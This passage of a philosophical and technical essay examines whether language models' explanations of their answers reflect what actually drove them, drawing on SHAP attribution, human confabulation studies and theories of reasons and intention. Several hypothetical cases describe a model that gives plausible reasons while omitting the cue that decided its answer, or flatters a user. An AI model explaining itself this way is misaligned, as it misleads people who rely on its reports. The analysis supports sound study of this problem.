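*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), a later paper co-written by two of the critics, traces the fault to the choice of v, not to the Shapley value itself, and proposes versions of v that avoid the known bad cases. To see how changing v can help, let v(S) be 1 if the facts in S guarantee the output and 0 if they do not. For the input (1, 0, 1), x₁ and x₂ then get 1/2 each and x₃ gets nothing. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and smallest sufficient sets as equally valid standards, because Shapley values average over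 a neighbourhood of cases while smallest sufficient sets concern one case. That seems right, but someone who asks why the model gave *this* answer is asking about one case.

Even people who accept the definition of Shapley values may not get accurate values from software. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's results with exact calculations for 3,200 predictions by small classifiers. The software ranked the inputs in the correct order for only 113 of them.

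### What would happen if we changed the factor?

A factor can get a large positive credit even when increasing it would lower the output, though people often read such a credit as a sign that more of the factor would raise the output further. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x gets a credit of 2. But the output is already at its maximum there, so any change to x lowers it.

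Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every method that is *complete*, meaning that the credits add up to the difference from the average output, and *linear*, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's credit depends only on its own effect. SHAP is both. Suppose we want to use an input's credit to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when that input changes a little, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Then

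specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where these are the test's worst-case chances of being right when each hypothesis is true. A coin flip does as well. The proof shows that for any credit and any local behaviour, some model has both. It assumes that inputs can take many values, that the comparison cases include some outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks.

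The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs.

The theorem does not cover two cues that are simply present or absent, but a similar loss occurs with them. A second model might pick B in 20% of runs with neither cue, 67.5% with the note, 42.5% with the remark and 90% with both. Its credits are again 0.475 and 0.225. Deleting the note from the full prompt lowers this model's rate of picking B by 47.5 points, but lowers the original model's rate by only 30. A researcher who has run all four prompts can already see this difference and has no reason to keep only the two credits.

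*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a comparable weakness inside language models. The study compared the SHAP scores of 116 features (patterns extracted from a model's activations) with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. The scores correlated modestly with the size of each feature's effect (0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups) but did not significantly predict its direction.

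### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Credits can also test a self-explanation without any planted cue. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, reason that if an explanation is faithful, the model should have relied on the same parts of the question when writing it as when choosing the answer. Their measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each token of the input contributed to the answer, then how much it contributed to each token of the explanation. A prompt of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so they sample about 200. They divide each credit by the total size of all the credits, average over the tokens of the output, and compare the two resulting lists c:

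CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance(c for the answer, c for the explanation).

A score of 1 means the model relied on each part of the input in the same proportions for its answer and its explanation, and a score near 0 means the two sets of proportions are unrelated. Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, all now old, on 100 examples from each of five tasks. For explanations given after the answer, average scores on three of the tasks were between −0.19 and 0.25. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training, and model size made no clear difference.

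Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could use the same words in different ways when it answers and when it explains. The erythropoietin case suggests a further problem. The note may lead the model to defend the liver in its reply. If so, the note contributes to both the answer and the reply, and the CC-SHAP score could be high even though the reply never mentions the note.

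The same problem affects attempts to train for agreement. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of answers and explanations, with credits for both, and found that comparing how the credits ranked the inputs was more reliable than cosine similarity. They then used preference training to favour explanations whose credits matched those of the answer. This improved the match without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training on the same examples improved it much less. But a model could improve its match by relying more on the note while writing its explanation, without ever mentioning the note.

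*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead picks out the parts of the text with the most credit, puts them into words, and compares that description with the model's own explanation. In the example with two cues, the description would name the note. But it would be an outside observer's account of the model, not a self-explanation.

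## Can something cause a choice without being the reason for it?

The causal accounts in the last three sections can show that the expert's note affected the model's answer. But a factor can affect a choice without being the reason the chooser acted on, and someone who leaves it out of an explanation may still have the reason right. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over such cases since Nisbett and Wilson concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices.

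### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, supposedly for a consumer survey. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. They cited features such as the knit, weave or sheerness. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no. The same effect appeared among 378 people who judged four nightgowns that did differ.

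In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and then took a word-association test. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead, they said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. People also credited influences that had no effect. In one experiment, 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept. A promise that the shocks would do "no permanent damage" made no difference to their predictions, but most of those who had read it said it had.

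Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't at this one. Such explanations are often right because the general theories behind them are often right, but a stranger with the same theories should be able to explain the choice just as accurately.

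Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence someone. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Across the four ratings, the readers' reports correlated with the outsiders' guesses at 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness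 only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They acknowledged the limits of these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Position may have been only one of several things a choice depended on, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. Some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that position itself was the cause. People may have compared the stockings from left to right, following a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as this one, take the next". On Woodward's test, position would still be a cause, since moving a pair to the right would make people more likely to choose it. But the rule would be a step between position and choice, and people might have been able to report it. A philosopher's commentary on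 Newell and Shanks adds that a choice between identical goods encourages people to invent a reason, because there is no difference to report. The commentary compares this to testing colour vision in dim light. This objection is fair for the stockings but weaker for the nightgowns.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it cannot show that any particular shopper gave a wrong explanation, because some would have chosen the rightmost pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen, then asked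 why they had chosen it.

People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% even counting those they mentioned in interviews afterwards. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those features cannot have been why they chose. But a few explanations fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice had survived.

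*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a second experiment, with 80 people, in which software compared the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with that of 163 explanations of swapped ones. The comparison found very few differences, so a fluent and specific explanation is weak evidence that it describes how the person chose. The similarity doesn't show that people usually invent explanations of their real choices, because it could also arise if people are good at making an invented explanation sound like a true one.

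### The considerations and what lies behind them

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that people in the stocking study were not mistaken about their reasons. He distinguishes the considerations a person acts on, which this report calls motivating reasons, from whatever makes her treat them as reasons. Position belongs to the second group. It may explain why the pair on the right seemed sheerer, but the shopper acted on its supposed sheerness. When she says "I chose it because it was sheerer", she reports her reason correctly, even though the stockings were not sheerer. Othello likewise acted on something false, that Desdemona had been unfaithful.

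Sandis imagines a Professor Moody, who thinks he grades essays purely on merit, though his moods affect what he sees in them. On a bad day he finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, when on a good day he might have found it imaginative. His mood explains what he believes about the essay, why he counts those beliefs as reasons for the grade, and how much weight he gives each one. But his reasons are the merits and faults he sees. The mood is a background influence, because he does not think "I am in a bad mood, so this deserves a C". He deceives himself about how reliable his grading is, which is a different mistake from misreporting his reasons.

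Sandis thinks part of the trouble is the phrase "the reason for". BSE can be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the position of the stockings can be the reason for a shopper's choice without being *her* reason for choosing. Nisbett and Wilson switch freely between asking for people's reasons and asking what influenced them. Sandis suggests that people might have answered differently if they had been asked only about influences. Nisbett and Wilson did ask about position, and people denied that it had any effect, but Sandis wonders how people understood the question. He also accepts that people are often unaware of background influences. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar charge, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

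Sandis describes a manager, Frank, who hires Arno rather than Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from a gender bias that he does not know he has. Frank hired Arno because of the bias, but calling the bias his real reason wrongly suggests that he never acted on his belief about typing. Sandis thinks that whether an act counts as a hate crime could depend on whether the person discriminated for reasons to do with race or only under the influence of a bias.

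Sandis does not think that people are always right about their reasons. To find out whether a stated reason affected a choice, he asks whether the person would have made the same choice whatever she took her reason to be. In a marketing study from the 1950s, housewives tried the same detergent in three different boxes. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, and they praised the one in the third box. Sandis argues that a box sells detergent by making people believe the detergent is good, so it wouldn't change what they bought if it didn't change that belief.

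### Which came first?

Sandis says the evidence confirms this for position as well as packaging. That is too strong a claim for the stocking study, in which nobody checked whether the pairs looked different to people before they chose. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, finds it odd to suppose that identical pairs would have looked different from the start. People may have settled on a pair first and only then come to see it as sheerer. If so, its sheerness was not their reason, even if they sincerely cited it, because by Davidson's standard a reason must cause the choice.

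In another experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), people watched one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Most people who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. This supports Sandis, because a background influence changed the merits that people saw. Those who saw the cold version may really have been irritated by these traits, but they said that the traits had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had made the traits irritating.

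Keeling also replies that even if sheerness was the shopper's reason, she overstated how much it explained her choice. In a later book with Lee Ross, Nisbett conceded that people in the study may have had the reasons they gave, but he still called their causal analysis "inadequate or incomplete".

Keeling argues that people have an obligation to explain their attitudes, but that this means knowing and stating their motivating reasons, not the influences behind them. The obligation therefore didn't require shoppers in the stocking study to mention the position of the stockings. If a friend prefers an expensive yogurt and says that the advertising made it look sophisticated, we think something is wrong with her preference. We expected to hear about the flavour. Keeling thinks people make up reasons because they want to have met the obligation to explain their attitudes. That would explain why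 they do it even when researchers tell them that nobody will read what they write. It would also explain why nobody in the stocking study mentioned position without being asked.

Whether someone should mention a background influence seems to depend more on what the listener needs. A friend who likes the stockings has little need to hear about the table. But if Maureen hears only that Arno types faster, she may be seriously misled and go away to practise her typing.

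Keeling also points out that other experiments do not depend on how we interpret the stockings, and Sandis largely agrees. He accepts that people in choice-blindness experiments may invent reasons, perhaps because they had none and assumed they must have. He says the same about the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's interviews on harmless taboo violations, such as incest that hurts nobody. People offered one reason after another, the interviewer showed that each was irrelevant, and they rarely changed their minds. Sandis concludes that their judgements had causes but no grounds. The two sides agree that a stated reason can play no part in a choice or judgement. They disagree about how often this happens, and a single explanation will not settle that.

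### Two readings of the expert's note

The model in the erythropoietin case chose the liver and cited three facts about it without mentioning the expert's note. If we suppose for now that a model can act on considerations at all, we can read this in two ways. On Sandis's reading, the note works like Professor Moody's mood. It makes the facts about the liver seem weightier than they are, but those facts are still the model's motivating reasons for choosing the liver. The model reports its reasons correctly and leaves out a background influence. On the other reading, the note produces the answer, and the model then finds facts to support it that played no part in the choice.

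To find out which reading is right, we have to keep the note and change the facts. Adding and removing the note isn't enough, because the note would change the answer on either reading. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, suggests a similar check for people. If someone says he helped out of kindness but really wanted some benefit, we would expect him not to help when he had nothing to gain. With the stockings, an experimenter could put a visibly finer pair on the far left, leave everything else in place, and see whether people switch to it.

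The model learned about the liver in training, so researchers would need to move the facts into the prompt. They could ask about a hormone in an invented animal and supply a short description. It says that the animal's liver makes many of its blood proteins and is the main source of the hormone before birth, and that its kidneys contain cells that detect low oxygen. The question is which organ makes most of the hormone in adults, and the note says that an expert chose the liver. In a second version, the description gives the two facts about the liver to the spleen instead. The note still says liver. These invented figures show what each reading predicts:

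| How often the model picks the liver | Facts support the liver | Facts support the spleen |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 20% | 5% |
| With the note, if it works through the facts | 85% | 10% |
| With the note, if the facts are decoration | 85% | 80% |

If the note works by making the facts seem more important, it should have little effect once the facts no longer favour the liver. In the middle row, the note adds 65 points when the facts favour the liver and only 5 when they don't. In the bottom row, it adds 65 and 75 points in the same two cases. A real model could easily fall between these rows, with the note working partly through the facts and partly without them.

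The researchers should also look at how the explanations change. If the model now picks the spleen and cites the facts that have moved there, its answer and its explanation have both changed with the facts, as Sandis would expect. If it instead picks the kidneys and mentions only the cells that detect low oxygen, which were in the description all along, then the change in the facts altered its answer but does not appear in its explanation.

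Suppose instead that the model still picks the liver, and now says that the liver is a large organ with a rich blood supply. The model may be ready to find a reason for the liver whatever the description says, or the new facts might be a genuine backup that would have been enough by itself, like the second cue in the either-cue model. To find out, the researchers would have to counter those facts as well, and then any further reasons the model gave, much as Haidt's interviewer did. If the model still picks the liver after every change, its answer does not depend on the reasons it gives. The model might even keep saying that the liver is the main source before birth, although the description now says that the spleen is. It would then be repeating what is generally true of livers, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson think people do.

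A drop to 10% would not quite prove Sandis's reading, because an expert's opinion is evidence, unlike a mood or a place on a table. The model might treat the note as a reason in its own right and give it less weight when the description makes the expert look wrong. In that case the note is one of the considerations the model acted on, and a reply that leaves it out misreports the model's reasons even by Sandis's standard. To distinguish this from an influence like Professor Moody's mood, researchers could restore the original facts and then add, as in the earlier test, that the expert had misread the question.

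Tests of models usually change the suspected influence and keep the other facts the same. In the nursing example from Matton and colleagues, swapping the candidates' genders changed the model's choice, but its explanations still cited age and skills. Gender may have affected how the model judged those qualities, as Frank's bias affected what he believed about typing. Or the model may have favoured the woman regardless and cited whichever qualities supported choosing her. To find out, researchers would have to keep the genders the same, give the woman's skills and experience to the man, and see whether the model still chose her.

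## Can a model have reasons of its own?

When a room gets cold, its thermostat turns on the heating. The cold is the reason why the heating came on, but nobody thinks it was the *thermostat's* reason for turning it on. A language model is far more complicated than a thermostat, and the test with the invented animal was based on the assumption that a model can act on considerations, such as facts about the liver. If it can't, "the model's reason" just means a cause of its output.

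### What the thermostat lacks

A woman who turns on the heating because the room is cold treats the cold as favouring that action. In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh bases an account of motivating reasons on this idea. The account suggests that, to act for the same reason, a system needs to represent the cold, have an aim that makes the cold relevant, and treat the cold as favouring what it does. A thermostat arguably meets the first two conditions in a crude way, since it has a sensor and a target temperature. The hard question is what it takes to treat something as favouring an action.

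Paul Boghossian holds that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss this view in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*. If taking premises to justify a conclusion requires beliefs and models have none, models do not reason. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think this condition is too strict, because it would exclude unconscious reasoning and animal reasoning. They look instead at how a system gets from one state to the next. A model that produces "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" may have learned only that association. A model that gets from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" by the same procedure, whatever P and Q are about, is doing something more like reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general procedure for syllogisms, but that facts stored elsewhere in the model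 can override it when they conflict with the conclusion. Beliefs can similarly interfere with people's reasoning, since people tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion.

### Reasons without awareness

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask for much less. They count a piece of information as a system's motivating reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, even if the system is not aware of it.

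Their main example is a manager, Herbert, who chooses between job applicants with the help of a program. He would shortlist April, but the program ranks her lower. April went to Yale after her mother bribed the university to admit her. In the program's ranking, the bribe cancels the credit April would otherwise get for Yale and also counts against her as evidence of poor character. Herbert agrees that it cancels the credit, but he thinks it also counts in her favour, because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. To decide whether to trust the program over his own judgement, he needs to know how it treated the bribe. He can't learn this from a counterfactual explanation such as "if her mother had not bribed Yale, the program would have recommended her", because that could be true whether the bribe counted against April or only cancelled the credit for Yale.

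Herbert could find out by entering another applicant, one whose mother tried to bribe Yale but who was rejected and studied elsewhere. If the attempted bribe lowers her ranking, the program treats bribery as a reason against hiring. If it makes no difference, bribery probably only cancels the credit for Yale. So these roles are patterns of cause and effect that researchers can test for, although they are more detailed than a list of causes.

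Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that such patterns are enough. On causal views, acting for a reason involves taking something to count in favour of the action, which is a normative attitude. Graff argues that it is unclear how the causal states or dispositions of a black-box model could give it such an attitude. The thermostat illustrates the objection. It comes close to meeting Baum and colleagues' standard, because it has information about the temperature and that information helps determine what it does.

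Baum and colleagues might accept this, since they say they use "motivating reason" loosely, and Herbert gets the information he needs either way. In a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the stronger claim that it can be right to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. Their argument begins with the fact that people use AI systems because they do their jobs well. The 2022 paper suggests that this might matter because a hiring program that works well must respond, across many different applicants, to facts that favour hiring someone, and it can't do that by luck. But a good thermostat also responds reliably to a fact that favours turning on the heating. Success shows that a system tracks normative reasons, and Graff can agree with that while denying that they are the system's motivating reasons.

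Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network might have no decision process of the relevant kind, or one that is hidden or too complex for people to understand. They propose building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs, and reading the reasons from it. They point out that explanations of human actions also simplify, although *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the claim that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. But two systems can give all the same outputs and still work differently. The either-cue and note-first models gave the same answer to every prompt, yet only one of them used the remark when both cues were present. A simpler system chosen because its outputs match a model's could therefore be wrong about whether the model used the remark.

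### Whatever makes best sense of the behaviour

Interpretationists, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Interpretationists think it is a mistake to look inside the system for a special attitude. Daniel Dennett is a well-known interpretationist, as is Davidson, who also held that reasons are causes. For interpretationists, a model's reason for an answer is the consideration that makes most sense of the answer, given everything else the model does and would do.

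Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this way of thinking to automated decisions. People explain even official, high-stakes decisions by what the decision-maker believed and wanted. Zerilli argues that the same kind of explanation is often enough to tell us whether an automated decision was justified, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour, though sometimes we need a deeper one.

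Graff replies that an interpretation of this kind has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. The interpreter must be able to answer further questions about why each consideration mattered, and the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. One example, which Baum and colleagues also use, is an image classifier that labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it. If we ask why snow should count in favour of "wolf", we can say the wolves in the training pictures probably stood in snow. That explains the mistake, but it doesn't give us a point of view from which the snow seemed relevant.

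This objection is weaker against language models. If we ask a model why an expert's opinion matters, we will get the answer that experts are usually right. That answer is another self-explanation and may be false, but we can check it against the model's behaviour. A model that follows the expert's note because experts are usually right should mostly stop following it when we add that this expert misread the question. If the model passes many tests like this, it is harder to say that it has no recognisable concerns.

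Goldstein and Levinstein looked for behaviour of this kind and found the evidence inconclusive. Some supporting evidence comes from experiments by Mei and colleagues, in which an early version of ChatGPT offered its partner more in a bargaining game if it had previously received offers itself. Coding agents provide stronger evidence because they break a large task into parts, write a plan, follow it, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the plan.

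On the other side, the user sets the agent's goal. Goldstein and Levinstein say that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, although this matters less for agents that save notes between sessions. They also cite Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in a question's wording can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to find one goal behind all its behaviour.

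Two replies have been suggested to the objection that a model's outputs are too inconsistent for it to have aims of its own. One is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own aims, so the agent playing chess in one conversation has no interest in the poem written in another. The other is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the outputs, and that the model does not always say what it believes. But if we can explain every inconsistency by saying that the model was lying to please someone, no behaviour could count against this second reply.

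Some variation in a model's answers is compatible with its having reasons of its own. An agent with a settled aim of getting the answer right should sometimes change its answer when it learns what an expert thinks. The worrying changes follow from something irrelevant, like a stray space or the order of the options. A useful test would therefore compare how much a model's answers change when the evidence changes with how much they change when only the wording does.

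Goldstein and Levinstein also consider representationalism, the view of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent things and have the right effects. They think models do represent things. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. From its activations, a separate program could classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. It is still uncertain whether states like these guide what a large model does steadily enough to count as beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find out sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

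### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks that neither kind of evidence could settle the matter in models' favour. His conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he says requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and must have *intrinsic* intentionality, meaning that its states are about things for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake.

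Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer. They learn statistical patterns in text and draw each token from the resulting probabilities, which in his view doesn't involve weighing alternatives or committing to one. He thinks the same of models that write out their reasoning first, because they generate that reasoning in the same way. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises and later generate a defense of breaking one, without treating either as binding.

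Keshet is surely right that a random draw is not a choice. But most of what we want to explain happens before the draw. In the erythropoietin case, the draw settles whether a particular run gives B, but it does not explain why the note raised the rate of B from 20% to 85%. Suppose someone rules out eight restaurants because they are too expensive and tosses a coin between the remaining two. Ruling out the eight was still a choice made for a reason, even though the final pick was random. At temperature zero, a model doesn't sample at all, and Keshet presumably would not say that it then begins to choose.

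So the argument depends on his claim that the computation before the draw responds to statistical patterns rather than reasons. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that, because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is *all* it does. Later training rewards other things, such as answers that people prefer. The training goal also does not fully describe what the trained system does, just as "it helped their ancestors to reproduce" does not fully describe what people do. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, we have to study the trained model. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that an agent can respond to reasons without being highly intelligent or always doing what is best. A weak capacity is enough, and current models arguably show some of it.

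Keshet could grant all this and still say that nothing means anything *to* the model. Othello-GPT weakens the comparison with a thermometer, because people decided what the thermometer's reading would stand for, but nobody assigned meanings to the model's activations, and researchers had to discover what they tracked. Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be able to be wrong, and that a history of selection can supply the standard for error. If training favoured an internal state because it tracked something, the state is wrong when it fails to track that thing. But Keshet also requires a subject for whom the state has meaning, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would detect one.

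One can also accept his conclusion about responsibility and still hold that models have motivating reasons. A toddler who reaches for a biscuit because it is sweet seems to act for a reason, though nobody holds her morally responsible for it. Defenders of models' reasons can argue that a model is more like the toddler than like an adult who makes a promise. They would still have to explain what makes a model care about anything in the way a toddler does.

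### Changing the concept

The requirements may be too closely modelled on people. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) make this complaint about theories of content, which try to explain what makes a word or a mental state be about something. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. She wants to know whether her low income, her late credit card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter led to the score. The bank can show her millions of calculations but can't tell her what any of them means. Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of content could help answer her question if we removed the features that fit only humans and kept the more general conditions behind them. They set aside whether the system is conscious.

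We could treat the concept of a motivating reason in the same way. When people treat something as a reason, they often have a conscious thought in its favour. The more general condition might be that the system can give the consideration more or less weight as other information comes in. The thermostat would fail this condition because it responds to a low reading in the same way whatever else is true. A model that disregards a note from an expert who misread the question would partly meet it. David Chalmers has made a similar proposal, that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes" in models, meaning states that share some features of belief and desire without everything these involve in people. Millière and Buckner describe this proposal as a middle path.

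We risk removing so much from the concept that it no longer answers the original question. If Lucie hears that the system's reason was her late payments, she may assume that someone or something considered them and thought they mattered. Graff worries about this kind of false expectation and thinks it could lead people to rely on these systems too much. By 2025 Cappelen and Dever were defending a bolder view that doesn't require revising the concept. As Millière and Buckner report their argument, our ordinary ways of recognising that someone has answered a question are reliable, models answer questions by those standards, and answering requires beliefs and intentions. A sceptic will dispute the starting point and say that the model produced text which we took as an answer.

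### Would it still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts in a way that researchers can test without first settling what a mind is. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so getting the money was his intention. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was only a side effect.

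The formal version uses a causal model of the kind that Halpern uses, with added variables for the agent's decision and for its utility U, a number that measures how well things go for the agent. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ one it could have followed instead. The agent intends to cause the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it],

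and if no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do. E stands for the expected value. In words, once we guarantee the outcome, the alternative is at least as good, so the outcome was what made π worth choosing. The requirement that the sets be as small as possible keeps side effects out. Because Y can contain several outcomes, the definition also allows for combined reasons. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would not have given for any one of these benefits alone, she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

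One of their examples is a program that recommends shows and scores 1 whenever the user watches. Suppose, with invented proportions, that a third of users like comedy, a third like drama, and a third have fallen asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The program always recommends an addictive show that every awake user will watch. It could instead always recommend a comedy.

| User | Addictive show | Comedy | Comedy, with watching guaranteed for drama fans |
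|---|---|---|---|
| Likes comedy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes drama | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

The guarantee raises the value of the comedy policy from 2/3 to 1, equal to that of the addictive show, so the program intends to make drama fans watch. Comparing the addictive show with always recommending drama shows that the program also intends to make comedy fans watch. It never intends the sleepers to "watch", because they would do so whatever it recommended. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision must be an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own picture of the world.

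The choice of alternative matters here as much as it did for the effect of the expert's note. A policy of matching each show to the user's taste would also have scored 1, even with no outcome guaranteed. If that policy is the alternative, then under the definition the program has no intention that would explain why it chose addictive shows over suitable ones.

Researchers rarely know what a language model's utilities are, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always does what is best for it, whatever the researchers change, and switches policy only when it gains by switching. They argue that GPT-4, which they tested, behaved enough like such an agent for the test to be useful.

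A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". These are individual conversations and do not show how often a model behaves this way.

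In one odd result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user how to make it. Or naming C-4 may have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case it may have known what it was doing the first time. In both cases, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

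The same thing could happen in the erythropoietin case. Suppose we suspect that the model agrees with the user's remark to please her. We could tell the model that she will be equally happy with any answer. If the rate of B then fell from 60% towards 20%, that would be some evidence for our suspicion. But the change might also make her sound less sure of her opinion, which would make her remark weaker evidence for B.

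The definition has two further limits for our purposes. First, it identifies what an agent is trying to bring about, while the expert's note and the facts about the liver bear on how to bring it about. A model could aim for a correct answer whether it relied on the note or on the facts. Second, the definition assumes that the behaviour was a decision. The nervous climber would not have needed to loosen his hold if someone had guaranteed that he would be rid of the other man's weight, so if we treat the loosening as his decision, the definition implies that he intended the result. A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, since it stops heating when something else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test applies to a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

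### Whose goal is it?

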